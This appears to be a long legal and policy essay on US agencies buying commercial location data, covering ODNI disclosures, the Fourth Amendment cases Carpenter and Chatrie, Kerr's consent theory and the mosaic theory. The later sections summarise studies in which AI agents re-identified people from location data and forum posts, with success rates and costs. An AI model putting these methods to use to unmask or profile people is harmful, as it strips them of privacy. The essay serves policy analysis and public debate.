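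The ATF canceled the contract six days after its director met with staff for Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican. The staff told him that Oregon, Maryland, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of such data, and that the FTC had treated similar sales as illegal. No court ordered the ATF to stop, and a future director could presumably sign a new contract.

### What the government has disclosed about its purchases

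In 2022, intelligence officials could not have given a full account of the commercial data their own agencies were buying. ODNI had asked the agencies what they were buying in early 2021 but received incomplete answers, so its advisers worked from a sample of purchases. The advisers wrote that the agencies could not improve how they handled commercial data until they knew what they were doing with it, and their first recommendation was to build a catalog of it.

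The advisers also said a catalog mattered because commercial data now included sensitive information on nearly everyone. The government could once have obtained such information, if at all, only by targeting someone it had a reason to investigate. Some agencies were buying it in bulk, including large amounts unlikely to be relevant to their work. ODNI kept the report classified until June 2023, about 17 months after the advisers finished it.

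ODNI published its first report on the agencies' purchases in September 2026. It was declassified on September 15, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* page. In a Lawfare article that November, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Justin Sherman (2026), who writes about data brokers, says the report is short but has new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. He says it also describes some of the ways they use the data and some of what they spend on it, and summarizes the framework ODNI adopted in 2024 for such purchases.

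This is an improvement on 2022, when the advisers had no complete inventory to draw on. It should continue, since intelligence policy now requires a public report every two years, according to AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026). But partial spending figures do not show total spending. Even a complete list of purchases would not show how many Americans were in the data, because one subscription can cover millions of phones and another only a few thousand companies.

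The 2022 report also covered less than the agencies' own definition of commercial data, which then, as now, included data that companies voluntarily provide only to the government. The advisers chose to consider only data that the general public could buy, and left products sold exclusively to governments for others to study. Anyone comparing the two reports would need to check whether the newer one counts those products, since including them could make it look as if the agencies had started buying more.

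Sherman objects mainly to the September report's omission of some agencies. He argues that the report widened the gap between intelligence agencies, which now publish something about their purchases, and federal law enforcement, which has no comparable report. ICE, the ATF and the IRS's criminal investigators are not part of the intelligence community. The FBI is only partly in it, so figures for its intelligence work would not necessarily include data it bought for ordinary criminal cases.

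Sherman wants Congress to make law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it. Without such a requirement, the public learned about the ATF's searches because Cloud happened to question the director at a hearing and Wyden's staff followed up. Agencies could object that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection, and that may be true of details such as which apps supply a particular tool. But they could still publish general figures, as intelligence agencies have done despite having at least as much reason for secrecy.

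### The case for buying

The simplest defense of these purchases is that anyone else can buy the same data. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in March 2026 that the FBI should use data that is commercially available, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026). It seems odd to let a marketing company track a suspect's phone while forbidding the FBI to look at the same records. Critics respond that the government, unlike a marketing company, can arrest and deport people.

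Cotton's argument also does not cover everything the government buys. Baumohl cites reports that the CIA paid AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its phone records for calls linked to terrorism suspects overseas. Finding terrorists is among the strongest reasons for buying data, but AT&T did not offer that service to the public. Baumohl also notes that some tools for searching location data from advertising are usually available only to government agencies.

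Officials have a better argument about foreign adversaries, who can buy much of the same data. ODNI's advisers warned that US agencies would be at a "significant disadvantage" if they lost access to some of it, CBS News reported. In April 2026, US Central Command told Congress it had received multiple reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch US personnel in the Middle East. It also said advertising identifiers were still active on Pentagon-issued phones, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office.

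An agency might reasonably buy such data to find out what an adversary could learn about US troops. That would justify buying data about places where troops live and work, but not the histories of every phone in a state such as Ohio. The threat is also a reason to restrict sales of the data, which would protect everyone, including the troops. The Justice Department has limited sales to some foreign countries, but Wyden objects that brokers in other countries can still buy Americans' data and resell it to the restricted ones.

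Pentagon officials also say they could not easily do without the data. Lindsay Rodman, a Pentagon lawyer, said requiring a warrant would create "serious obstacles", The Record reported. She is probably right about bulk searches, which could rarely meet the probable cause standard. In a memo to its units, the U.S. Space Force (2026) called commercial data "fundamentally essential" for intelligence, but warned that it could expose information about US persons. The memo sets rules for units that collect such data, so the Space Force, at least, evidently expects to keep using it.

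There is less evidence that purchased data helps solve crimes. Patel gave no example of the "valuable intelligence" he mentioned. The ATF's most detailed known case involved an arson near a defense contractor's offices. Investigators used Webloc to find phones that had been nearby, but the prosecutor and the judge were uncomfortable with data obtained without a warrant. The ATF then used a legal process available to it, getting a court order for cell tower records from phone companies. This account comes from the offices of two lawmakers who oppose such purchases, and Webloc may have been more useful in other cases.

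## Whether the Fourth Amendment covers location data the government buys

The prosecutor and the judge in the ATF's arson case had no Supreme Court decision on whether investigators needed a warrant for the location data they bought. The Court has ruled twice on phone location records, in 2018 and 2026. In both cases, the police had forced a company to hand over the records, and the Court held that the police had carried out a search. Agencies that buy from a willing seller argue that neither ruling applies to them. Whether they are right depends largely on why the Court protected the records.

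### *Carpenter* and the seven-day line

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police already suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores when they sought his location records. They used court orders, which required less than probable cause, rather than a warrant to make his wireless carriers turn over records of the cell sites (the antennas that connect phones to a network) his phone had used. The records covered 127 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), and placed Carpenter near the robberies as they happened.

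Carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. The case therefore looked a lot like *Smith v. Maryland*, with records of cell sites in place of dialed numbers, and the government argued that the third-party doctrine settled it.

The Court disagreed, partly because of how much the records reveal. A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police can look up where someone was months ago, before they had any reason to suspect him. The Court also doubted that people really share this information with their carriers, since a phone creates the records automatically and hardly anyone can get by without one. Justice Marshall had made much the same point about telephones in his *Smith* dissent, and the Court now accepted it for cell-site records.

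The ruling was narrow. The Court held that getting seven days of cell-site records was a search, but left open whether police could get a shorter period without a warrant. It also left the third-party doctrine in place for bank records and dialed numbers. Still, *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2021) points out that before the ruling, people had no Fourth Amendment rights in company records that they "did not make, cannot control, and likely do not even know exist". Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, nevertheless became the best-known defender of the view that the government can buy those records.

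### A robbery in Midlothian

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court answered the question about shorter periods. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and had seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more about him.

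Investigators applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, even when no Google app was open. It covered a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union, an area that included the church.

Google first gave the police location data, without names, for the 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside the circle. The police then picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

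The officers originally asked for the additional data on all 19. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, they narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Even so, the data on three of the nine showed trips to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. An agency that subscribes to a broker's database runs its own searches, so there may be nobody to insist on a shorter list.

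The lower courts disagreed about whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly did, but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use what officers found while reasonably relying on a faulty warrant. A panel of the appeals court thought there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and upheld the trial judge's decision in one sentence.

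### Why six justices found a search

The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that getting the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with her reasons.

Kagan argued that everything *Carpenter* relied on was at least as true of Location History. Cell-site records placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 meters. It typically records a phone's location 720 times a day and can estimate which floor of a building the phone is on. Because users also consult it as a diary of where they have been, Kagan thought it was more their own than cell-site records are, and closer to emails or photos they store online.

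The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer is private too, and that the Court has never exempted a search from the Fourth Amendment because it was small. (The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes.) More fundamentally, she wrote, police with access to such a database can look back over a record of everywhere a person has been and pick the two hours they want, a power she called "a virtual panopticon".

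This part of the opinion applies well to purchased data, since a broker's search tool also lets an official look up where people have been. The broker's records may have more gaps than Google's because they depend on which apps a phone runs, but Kagan did not think protection depended on how much data the police happen to get.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, which about two-thirds of Google's account holders had not done. Kagan pointed out that Google kept prompting people to enable it and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not explain how often Google would record their location or how the government might get the records. Almost everything people do on a smartphone also requires them to turn something on. She concluded that people do not let others freely pass their private information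 to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps, and whether the good-faith exception allows the evidence even if it was not. Chatrie's conviction may therefore stand. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that the warrant failed at least at the second and third steps, because it let officers choose whose data to examine without going back to a judge.

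How broad a warrant can be matters a great deal for mass surveillance. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. It reasoned that Google had to look through all 592 million accounts with Location History to find the few that matched, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the oral argument in *Chatrie*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser test, under which police would need probable cause to think that everyone in the area could provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. Under the Fifth Circuit's view, no judge could approve a search of a broker's whole database. Kavanaugh's test might allow a search covering the area around a crime scene, but probably not a search of every phone in Denver.

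### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch would drop the question of what privacy people reasonably expect and ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the words in the Fourth Amendment. He thought Location History was one of Chatrie's effects, meaning his personal property, even though Google held it. He compared this to handing car keys to a valet, which doesn't change who owns the car. Google's terms called the data the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized disclosure.

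It is unclear how this reasoning would apply if an agency bought the data. The woman in Tulsa with the weather app has no contract with the broker and cannot delete its copy of her movements, so her claim to own the data looks weaker than Chatrie's. But someone who buys a car from a valet does not become its owner, because the valet had no right to sell it. If the app likewise had no right to sell her location data, Gorsuch might say that the data was still hers when the government looked through it.

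Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that the *Miller* case on bank records settled the matter. He compared Google to a travel agency that, with a customer's permission, keeps a log of the customer's trips and uses it to improve its business. He argued that nobody would have thought the customer could object if a grand jury demanded the log. He also thought the case hardly worth deciding, because in July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

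Alito's best objection is to treating location data differently from other records. Bank and card records can also show that someone has visited a psychiatrist or given money to a church, and most people need a bank as much as they need a phone. Yet those records are still unprotected under *Miller*. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, a question Kagan doesn't answer in her opinion.

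Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of Alito's argument on the merits, but wrote separately to say that she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*. For her, what mattered was that Chatrie's movements were public and that he had voluntarily disclosed them to Google. (Justice Clarence Thomas, the third dissenter, joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case.)

### The argument that a willing seller changes everything

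The *Chatrie* opinion does not discuss data the government buys. An agency that wants to keep buying data can argue either that a purchase is not a search or that the seller consented to the search. People often treat these as the same argument, but *Chatrie* affects them differently.

The argument that a purchase is not a search starts from the fact that the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. On this view, if a company collects location data for its own reasons and then offers it for sale, officials do not intrude on anyone's privacy by buying it. *End-Running Warrants*, a Yale Law & Policy Review article, calls this "the State Action Problem" in its title. But courts treat a private company as part of the government when it acts as the government's agent, and Gorsuch relied on that rule because the police had made Google search its own database. The rule is harder to apply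 to a broker that built its database for advertisers, though perhaps not to a contractor that sells only to government agencies.

Some of Kagan's wording supports the agencies. She wrote that police intrude on people's privacy "when they demand the information". But she also wrote of police "acquiring" and "accessing" location records, and an agency that buys records does both. Alito took the new rule to apply "every time they access any cell-phone location information from a third party", though he was attacking the rule and so had reason to make it sound broad.

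The law firm ZwillGen describes the clear holding of *Chatrie* as a rule about compelling companies to produce location data. That is the safest reading, since the case did not involve a purchase. Under that reading, a lower court could follow *Chatrie* and still approve the government's purchase of location data.

Kerr, by contrast, accepts that phone users have rights in these records, but argues that the company has rights in them too and can therefore consent to a government search. The Supreme Court has long held that if two people share an apartment, either one can usually let the police search the shared rooms while the other is out. In Kerr's view, companies have the same "common authority" over their business records, and selling access to them is a way of consenting, so the agency needs neither a warrant nor any suspicion. He wrote in 2021 that arguments for a different rule might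 succeed someday, but that this was the law for the foreseeable future.

*Chatrie* weakened the claim that a purchase is not a search much more than it weakened Kerr's argument. That claim had relied on the idea that people give up their privacy when an app collects their location, which Kagan rejected for Google's users. Kerr's argument relies on consent instead. The roommate who was out still expected privacy in the apartment, and the police did search it, but the other roommate's consent made the search lawful.

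### Whether the seller can consent for the user

On NPR in March 2026, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, compared data purchases to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key to someone's home, as Resch recounts in *Surveillance for Sale*. The landlord is a good choice for the comparison because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. The payment matters less, since a landlord could not let the police in for free either, and a roommate could probably accept payment to do so.

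It is unclear whether a company with a file of someone's movements is more like a landlord or a roommate. It resembles a roommate in that it uses the file every day for its own business and decides how long to keep it. But the file is worth money only because it describes another person's life, and that person doesn't know who is looking at it. Even a roommate's consent has limits. In 2006 the Court held that a resident who is at the door and objects can keep the police out even if a roommate consents, but a phone's owner is never present to object when a broker sells the data.

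Kagan's comparison of Location History to email makes Google more like the landlord, or a company that stores people's belongings. People don't consult a broker's advertising data as they would a diary, so in this respect it seems more like the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. The Court protected those records too, but it did not have to decide whether the carriers could have consented to share them, because the police had compelled them to.

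Tokson (2024) argues that phone users keep a privacy interest in their data, which remains "functionally private" even though companies trade it, so the government violates the Fourth Amendment by buying it. "Functionally private" seems right as a description, since hardly anyone's neighbors or employer will ever see a broker's file on them. Tokson also denies that people waive their rights by tapping "allow", because the explanations apps give are often insufficient or misleading and typically don't mention selling data to others. Kagan said something similar about Google's prompts two years later.

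Kerr (2023) partly agrees, arguing in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* that a private contract cannot define people's rights against the government, although many courts had ruled that accepting such terms reduces or eliminates those rights. But he also quotes his 2010 article, which suggested that the terms may help show whether a user has given the company power to consent on the user's behalf. If the company's power to consent comes from the terms, an app that never mentioned selling data to the government may not have it. If the power comes simply from the company's control of its own records, nothing the user does or refuses to do affects it.

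That second possibility is troubling because it makes the protection in *Chatrie* depend on the company. Google required the police to get a warrant, but on Kerr's theory the Constitution would have allowed it to sell them the same two hours of Chatrie's movements. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for the protection to depend on whether the government paid. They think the Court has laid a foundation for closing what they call the data broker loophole.

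Kerr could answer that privacy in a shared apartment also depends on the roommate, and that Congress can ban the sales if it dislikes the result. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a Michigan Law Review essay, observes that he tends to approach such questions from the government's perspective. That may explain his starting point, but it doesn't show that he has the consent cases wrong. *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, posted by Stanford Law School, reports that he found the ruling "surprising" and thought it might give people more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. If he is right, a rule from shared apartments may not apply to phones unchanged.

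ICE argues more narrowly that location data attached to an advertising identifier raises no Fourth Amendment concern because it isn't attached to a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious, and *Chatrie* makes it look weak. The first step in that case produced data on 19 users in Midlothian, also without names or phone numbers, and Kagan made no exception for it. Gorsuch wrote explicitly that the search had begun at that step.

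Browsing records, which the Pentagon also wanted to analyze, have a weaker claim to protection than location data. The Congressional Research Service describes a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which the court's lead opinion said that ordinary Google searches carry no reasonable expectation of privacy because people can avoid leaving a trail by phoning a restaurant or going to a library. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Kagan wrote about ordinary phone use. Colorado's highest court had already held that, under the state's constitution, police conduct a search when they obtain people's search terms from Google. The US Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

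### Dorf's argument that mass surveillance is already unlawful

Writing about the Anthropic dispute in March 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Cornell constitutional scholar Michael Dorf reached roughly the same conclusion as Jeff Dean's post on X, that mass surveillance is unlawful. But if so, a contract for "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes it already, and Anthropic had no need to ask for an exception. Dorf argued in a Dorf on Law post, *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to read the law correctly and stay within it.

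Dorf's post says flatly that mass surveillance "is not lawful". The summary of his longer column, *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, says only that it "may already be unlawful" under the Fourth Amendment, and the column also discusses when it could be legal. The cautious version is easier to defend. Dorf's main example is the surveillance that Snowden revealed in 2013, in which the government itself collected private information. *Chatrie* has since strengthened his case for location records that the government forces companies to hand over, but someone who accepts Kerr's argument about consent could agree and still think the Pentagon is allowed to buy the same records.

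Dorf's point about trust holds whichever side is right, because serious lawyers disagree and an "all lawful purposes" clause would have let the Pentagon choose the interpretation it preferred. Dorf also inferred from the Pentagon's refusal that it wanted to be able to carry out mass surveillance, but Michael's objection to a company setting the limits could also explain the refusal.

### The same two hours, obtained three ways

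Suppose a nurse in Richmond, Virginia, leaves work at three o'clock, drives to a union meeting, and then visits her sister's apartment. An FBI agent wants to know where she was between three and five.

If the agent demands the nurse's records from Google, the law is now fairly clear. Obtaining even two hours of records is a search and ordinarily requires a warrant, though *Chatrie* leaves room for police to act without one in an emergency. To get a warrant, the agent would need probable cause to think that the nurse's movements are evidence of a crime, and an interest in her union would not be enough. Google says it no longer has the records, but the same rule should apply to another company that does. The law is unsettled if the agent doesn't name her and instead asks for the records of everyone who was at the union hall.

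If the agent buys the records from a broker, the law is mostly unsettled. *Chatrie* makes it likely that the nurse has a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, especially if an ordinary app collected them in the background. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the broker can give that privacy away. ZwillGen notes that the Court also left open when a user has "truly shared" location data, and what kind of consent a company needs before it can make money from it. An app that clearly told the nurse it would sell her location data to the police would be in a stronger position than one that only offered her a weather forecast. No ruling since *Chatrie* appears to have resolved these questions, so agencies can keep buying the data on their own lawyers' advice.

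An agent who follows the nurse's car that afternoon is not conducting a search and needs no warrant or suspicion. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in where they go. There, officers had put a beeper in a container to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. A year later the Court held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search. So the agent may watch the nurse enter her sister's building but needs a warrant to use a tracking device to find out what happens in the apartment.

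Gorsuch asked why following someone for two hours should be so different from getting two hours of phone data, when the government learns much the same thing. Part of Kagan's answer is that agents have to decide to follow someone before that person sets out. They can't go back later and follow a trip that has already happened, or follow everyone in Richmond in case one of them becomes of interest. Physical surveillance is also expensive, which limits how many people the government can watch.

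That answer is harder to apply when cameras, drones or license plate readers track people. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because it involved only public roads, and the government could use that distinction to defend automated tracking in public. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that courts will accept this argument, since it would protect a woman inside an abortion clinic but let the government record everyone who walks through the door. According to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, *Chatrie* confirms that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy even in public. Courts have not yet decided such cases, so both views are predictions.

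### Why so few purchases reach a judge

The nurse would probably never learn of the purchase. According to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, which cites Tokson's research, agencies take "extraordinary steps" to keep purchases out of court documents to avoid scrutiny by judges. Some vendors' contracts forbid agencies to use or mention the data in legal proceedings. Locate X, the tool that Special Operations Command bought, reportedly came with such terms.

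Someone who reads in the news that the FBI has bought location data on millions of phones, and sues, would need standing. She must show that the government's conduct has harmed her or is about to, not merely that it might have. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. They lacked proof partly because the government kept its targets secret. A purchase of bulk data could be easier to challenge if a plaintiff could prove that a particular file included her phone, but the file is usually secret too.

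Criminal defendants have a better chance of getting a ruling, because they can ask a judge to exclude evidence against them, but only if prosecutors use that evidence. An agency can treat purchased data as a tip and then get its evidence for trial another way. Much intelligence work never leads to a trial. If the Pentagon had asked Claude to sort through the locations of everyone at a protest, officials might have written a report or added names to a list without charging anyone.

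To exclude evidence, a defendant also has to rely on his own Fourth Amendment rights. Chatrie could object to the police getting his data, but he could not exclude it on the ground that they had violated the rights of the other 18 users. A court reviewing the purchase of one suspect's records might therefore say little about whether an agency can buy records on a whole city.

The ATF's arson investigation might have produced a test case if prosecutors had relied on the Webloc data and a defendant had challenged it. But even a strong case takes years. Police got the warrant in *Chatrie* in June 2019, and seven years later the case went back to the appeals court with the warrant's legality still undecided. Laperruque and Ringrose think Congress could act faster.

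## Whether analyzing lawfully obtained data with AI is itself surveillance

If courts eventually agree with Kerr that a broker can consent to a search by selling its records, the Pentagon could lawfully buy a year of location records for every phone in Denver. Anthropic was mainly worried about the next step, using a model to search those records and produce a list of people. Judges have written much more about how the government gets information than about what it may infer from information it already has.

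### What language models add to database matching

Agencies were combining datasets long before language models existed. ICE, for example, has used a tool from the software company Palantir to link government and commercial records and find previously unnoticed connections between people. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that such tools typically looked for a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, in two datasets. Analysts had to sort the information into categories before the tools could use it.

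Language models can skip much of that preparation because they can process reports, interview transcripts and social media posts as written. They can also infer facts that aren't in the text, for example that someone who complains about school pickup and the price of diapers probably has young children. And they can link records that share no identifier, such as an anonymous account and a professional profile that describe the same unusual career.

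Language models also let an analyst ask open questions about a whole population. With an ordinary database, someone has to choose the search criteria first, for example by asking for every phone that was near a certain mosque on Friday. With a language model, Just Security points out, an analyst could ask who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organize an anti-abortion rally. Databases don't have a column for that, so the model has to make an estimate for each person.

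This kind of work used to take many people. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents in a domestic intelligence program that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

Purchased data would be only part of the material analyzed. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists purchased data, social media monitoring and intercepted communications as sources available to the intelligence agencies. Agencies also share records that people had to give the government. According to Nazzaro, ICE has been receiving taxpayer data from the IRS, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from the Transportation Security Administration.

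### Putting names to phones and anonymous accounts

AI tools are making it increasingly easy to identify phones' owners from location data that labels the phones with codes instead of names, according to a March 2026 letter on domestic surveillance published by the Colorado Attorney General (2026). The letter was responding to the argument that these codes make the Department of Homeland Security's purchases of such data defensible.

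Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested how easily AI can identify people from phone location data. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and, with their consent, generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. They added invented leisure stops and the kinds of gaps and errors found in a real broker's data. Then they gave each file to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, and let it search free public sources on the web.

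The agent named 18 of the 43 volunteers correctly and one wrongly, and narrowed four others down to the right household. After searching by hand, the researchers judged that 25 of the volunteers could be named at all, so the agent identified 72% of those. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, with no human involved. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude can evidently do some of the analysis that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use it for.

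In a 2007 study that Thees and colleagues use for comparison, a researcher took two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers, estimated where they lived, and looked up the addresses in an online phone directory. He could name about 5% of them. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Swiss agent also had people's workplaces and could consult a national register of buildings. Real location data can be noisier than artificial data, but it also shows which clubs and churches people go to, and a US agency could also search a paid database such as CLEAR.

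If the Swiss rates held for 10,000 phones at a protest, an agency would spend about $22,400 and get roughly 4,200 correct names and 230 wrong ones. The number of wrong names is especially uncertain because it is based on a single misidentification.

AI can also identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links from the users' posts and asked an AI agent to identify the users. The agent got 226 right and 25 wrong, and declined to guess for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

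The researchers acknowledge that people who post a link to their résumé are probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous, so the success rate for a cautious dissident would be lower. They also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seemed to identify nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to check those matches by hand and could not be certain they were correct.

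A larger test by Lermen and colleagues gives the best evidence that language models can do something older methods could not. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right, and it found 45% of the matches. An older statistical method, developed to identify people from anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. That method needs structured data such as film ratings, and most online writing is unstructured.

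### Guessing someone's politics

Inferring a person's traits has so far been less reliable than finding their name. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what people wrote about other subjects. The study used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users. It labeled the Reddit users by whether other members had approved of their comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The models did not see the comments from those two forums.

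The researchers scored the results using F1, which penalizes a model for both the people it misses and the people it wrongly includes. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here. On nonpolitical text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 for the Debate.org members and 0.799 for the Reddit users. Since the two parties were about equally represented, these scores mean it was wrong about roughly three in ten Debate.org members and one in five Reddit users.

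On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed nearly as much about people as arguments about politics did, while arguments about sports and fashion revealed much less. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" made the model more confident in its guesses. The models still did well after stricter filtering to remove anything that might be political.

The people in this study had all signaled their politics somewhere, so they may have been easier to classify than most Americans, and the models had only two answers to choose from. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. An error rate of one in five would make such a list poor evidence about any one person on it. The list might still be good enough for an official choosing which neighborhoods or online groups to watch, and the people the model misclassified would be watched too.

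### Whether an inference can be a search

The Supreme Court has said in passing that drawing a conclusion is not a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a heat sensor at Danny Kyllo's house and detected the warmth of lamps he was using to grow marijuana. The Court held that measuring the heat was a search. The dissenters thought the agents had only drawn inferences from heat that had already left the house. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in a footnote that if the dissenters meant only that "an inference is not a search", the majority agreed.

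If this is right, an official who guesses from a woman's lawfully purchased location data that she is pregnant has not searched her, and it is hard to see why using a model would change that. The same reasoning supports Rozenshtein's view that much of what people call surveillance isn't legally surveillance. But Scalia was answering a debating point about one house, and was not considering software that could make the same guess about every woman in a state.

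Other cases show that the government can lawfully have something and still need a warrant to look inside. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong company, whose employees opened the boxes and called the FBI. The agents obtained the films lawfully, but the Court held that watching them without a warrant was an unlawful search. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it held that police who take a phone from someone they arrest generally need a warrant to search it. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that when officials search communications they have already collected for foreign intelligence, the search must be reasonable in its own right.

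These cases seriously undermine the view that the Fourth Amendment stops applying once the government has the data. They are less helpful against the analysis of data bought from a broker, because a broker sells location records so that customers can analyze them, whereas the film company had not sold the FBI the right to watch its films. If the broker can consent to the sale on the phone owner's behalf, it can presumably also consent to the analysis. The cases are more useful against an agency that gets records for one purpose, such as paying medical bills, and then has a model search them for another.

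### The aggregation theory

Under an older argument, known as the aggregation or mosaic theory, combining many pieces of information can be a search even if getting each piece was not. The theory entered Fourth Amendment law in 2010 through *United States v. Maynard*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep he drove and followed its movements around the clock for four weeks, without a valid warrant. The government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case.

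The court accepted that anyone might see Jones make a particular trip, but pointed out that no stranger would see all of his trips for a month. It also reasoned that a month of trips reveals things that no single trip does. An observer learns little from one visit to a gynecologist, but would draw a different conclusion if a visit to a baby store followed a few weeks later. The term "mosaic" came from the government, which had long argued in secrecy cases that it must withhold harmless-looking facts because an enemy could piece them together.

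The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). Jones won unanimously, but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker rather than on the theory. Five justices showed some sympathy for the theory in separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that long-term tracking was a search in investigations of most crimes. (He later wrote the main dissent in *Chatrie*.) Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their political and religious beliefs more or less at will. Her question about GPS applies even more strongly to a language model given a file of phone locations.

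The chief judge of the appeals court, David Sentelle, had wanted the full court to rehear the case. He argued that if the privacy of one trip on a highway is zero, then "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". This is unconvincing, because pieces of information can reveal more together than they do separately. Other people may share the Tulsa woman's home address or her work address, but she is probably the only person with both.

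The objection that the theory gives police no workable line is harder to answer. Alito said that four weeks was clearly too long but did not say when the tracking became a search. Scalia asked why four weeks was obviously too long, and how the rule would apply to tracking a suspected thief for two days or a suspected terrorist for six months. Kerr collected many such questions in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, and urged courts to reject the theory. He preferred the traditional method, in which a judge asks whether each step was a search by itself.

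AI makes it harder to tell when combining records becomes a search. Suppose a model builds a profile of a teacher in Columbus from her voter registration, forty public posts and a year of card purchases. It's unclear which record would make the profiling a search, or whether it would matter if two agencies had each supplied half the records. Police are supposed to get a warrant before they search, so a rule they can apply only afterwards is of little use to them. A court could instead draw a fixed line, as *Carpenter* did with seven days of cell-site records, but there is no obvious place to draw one for a mixture of posts and purchases.

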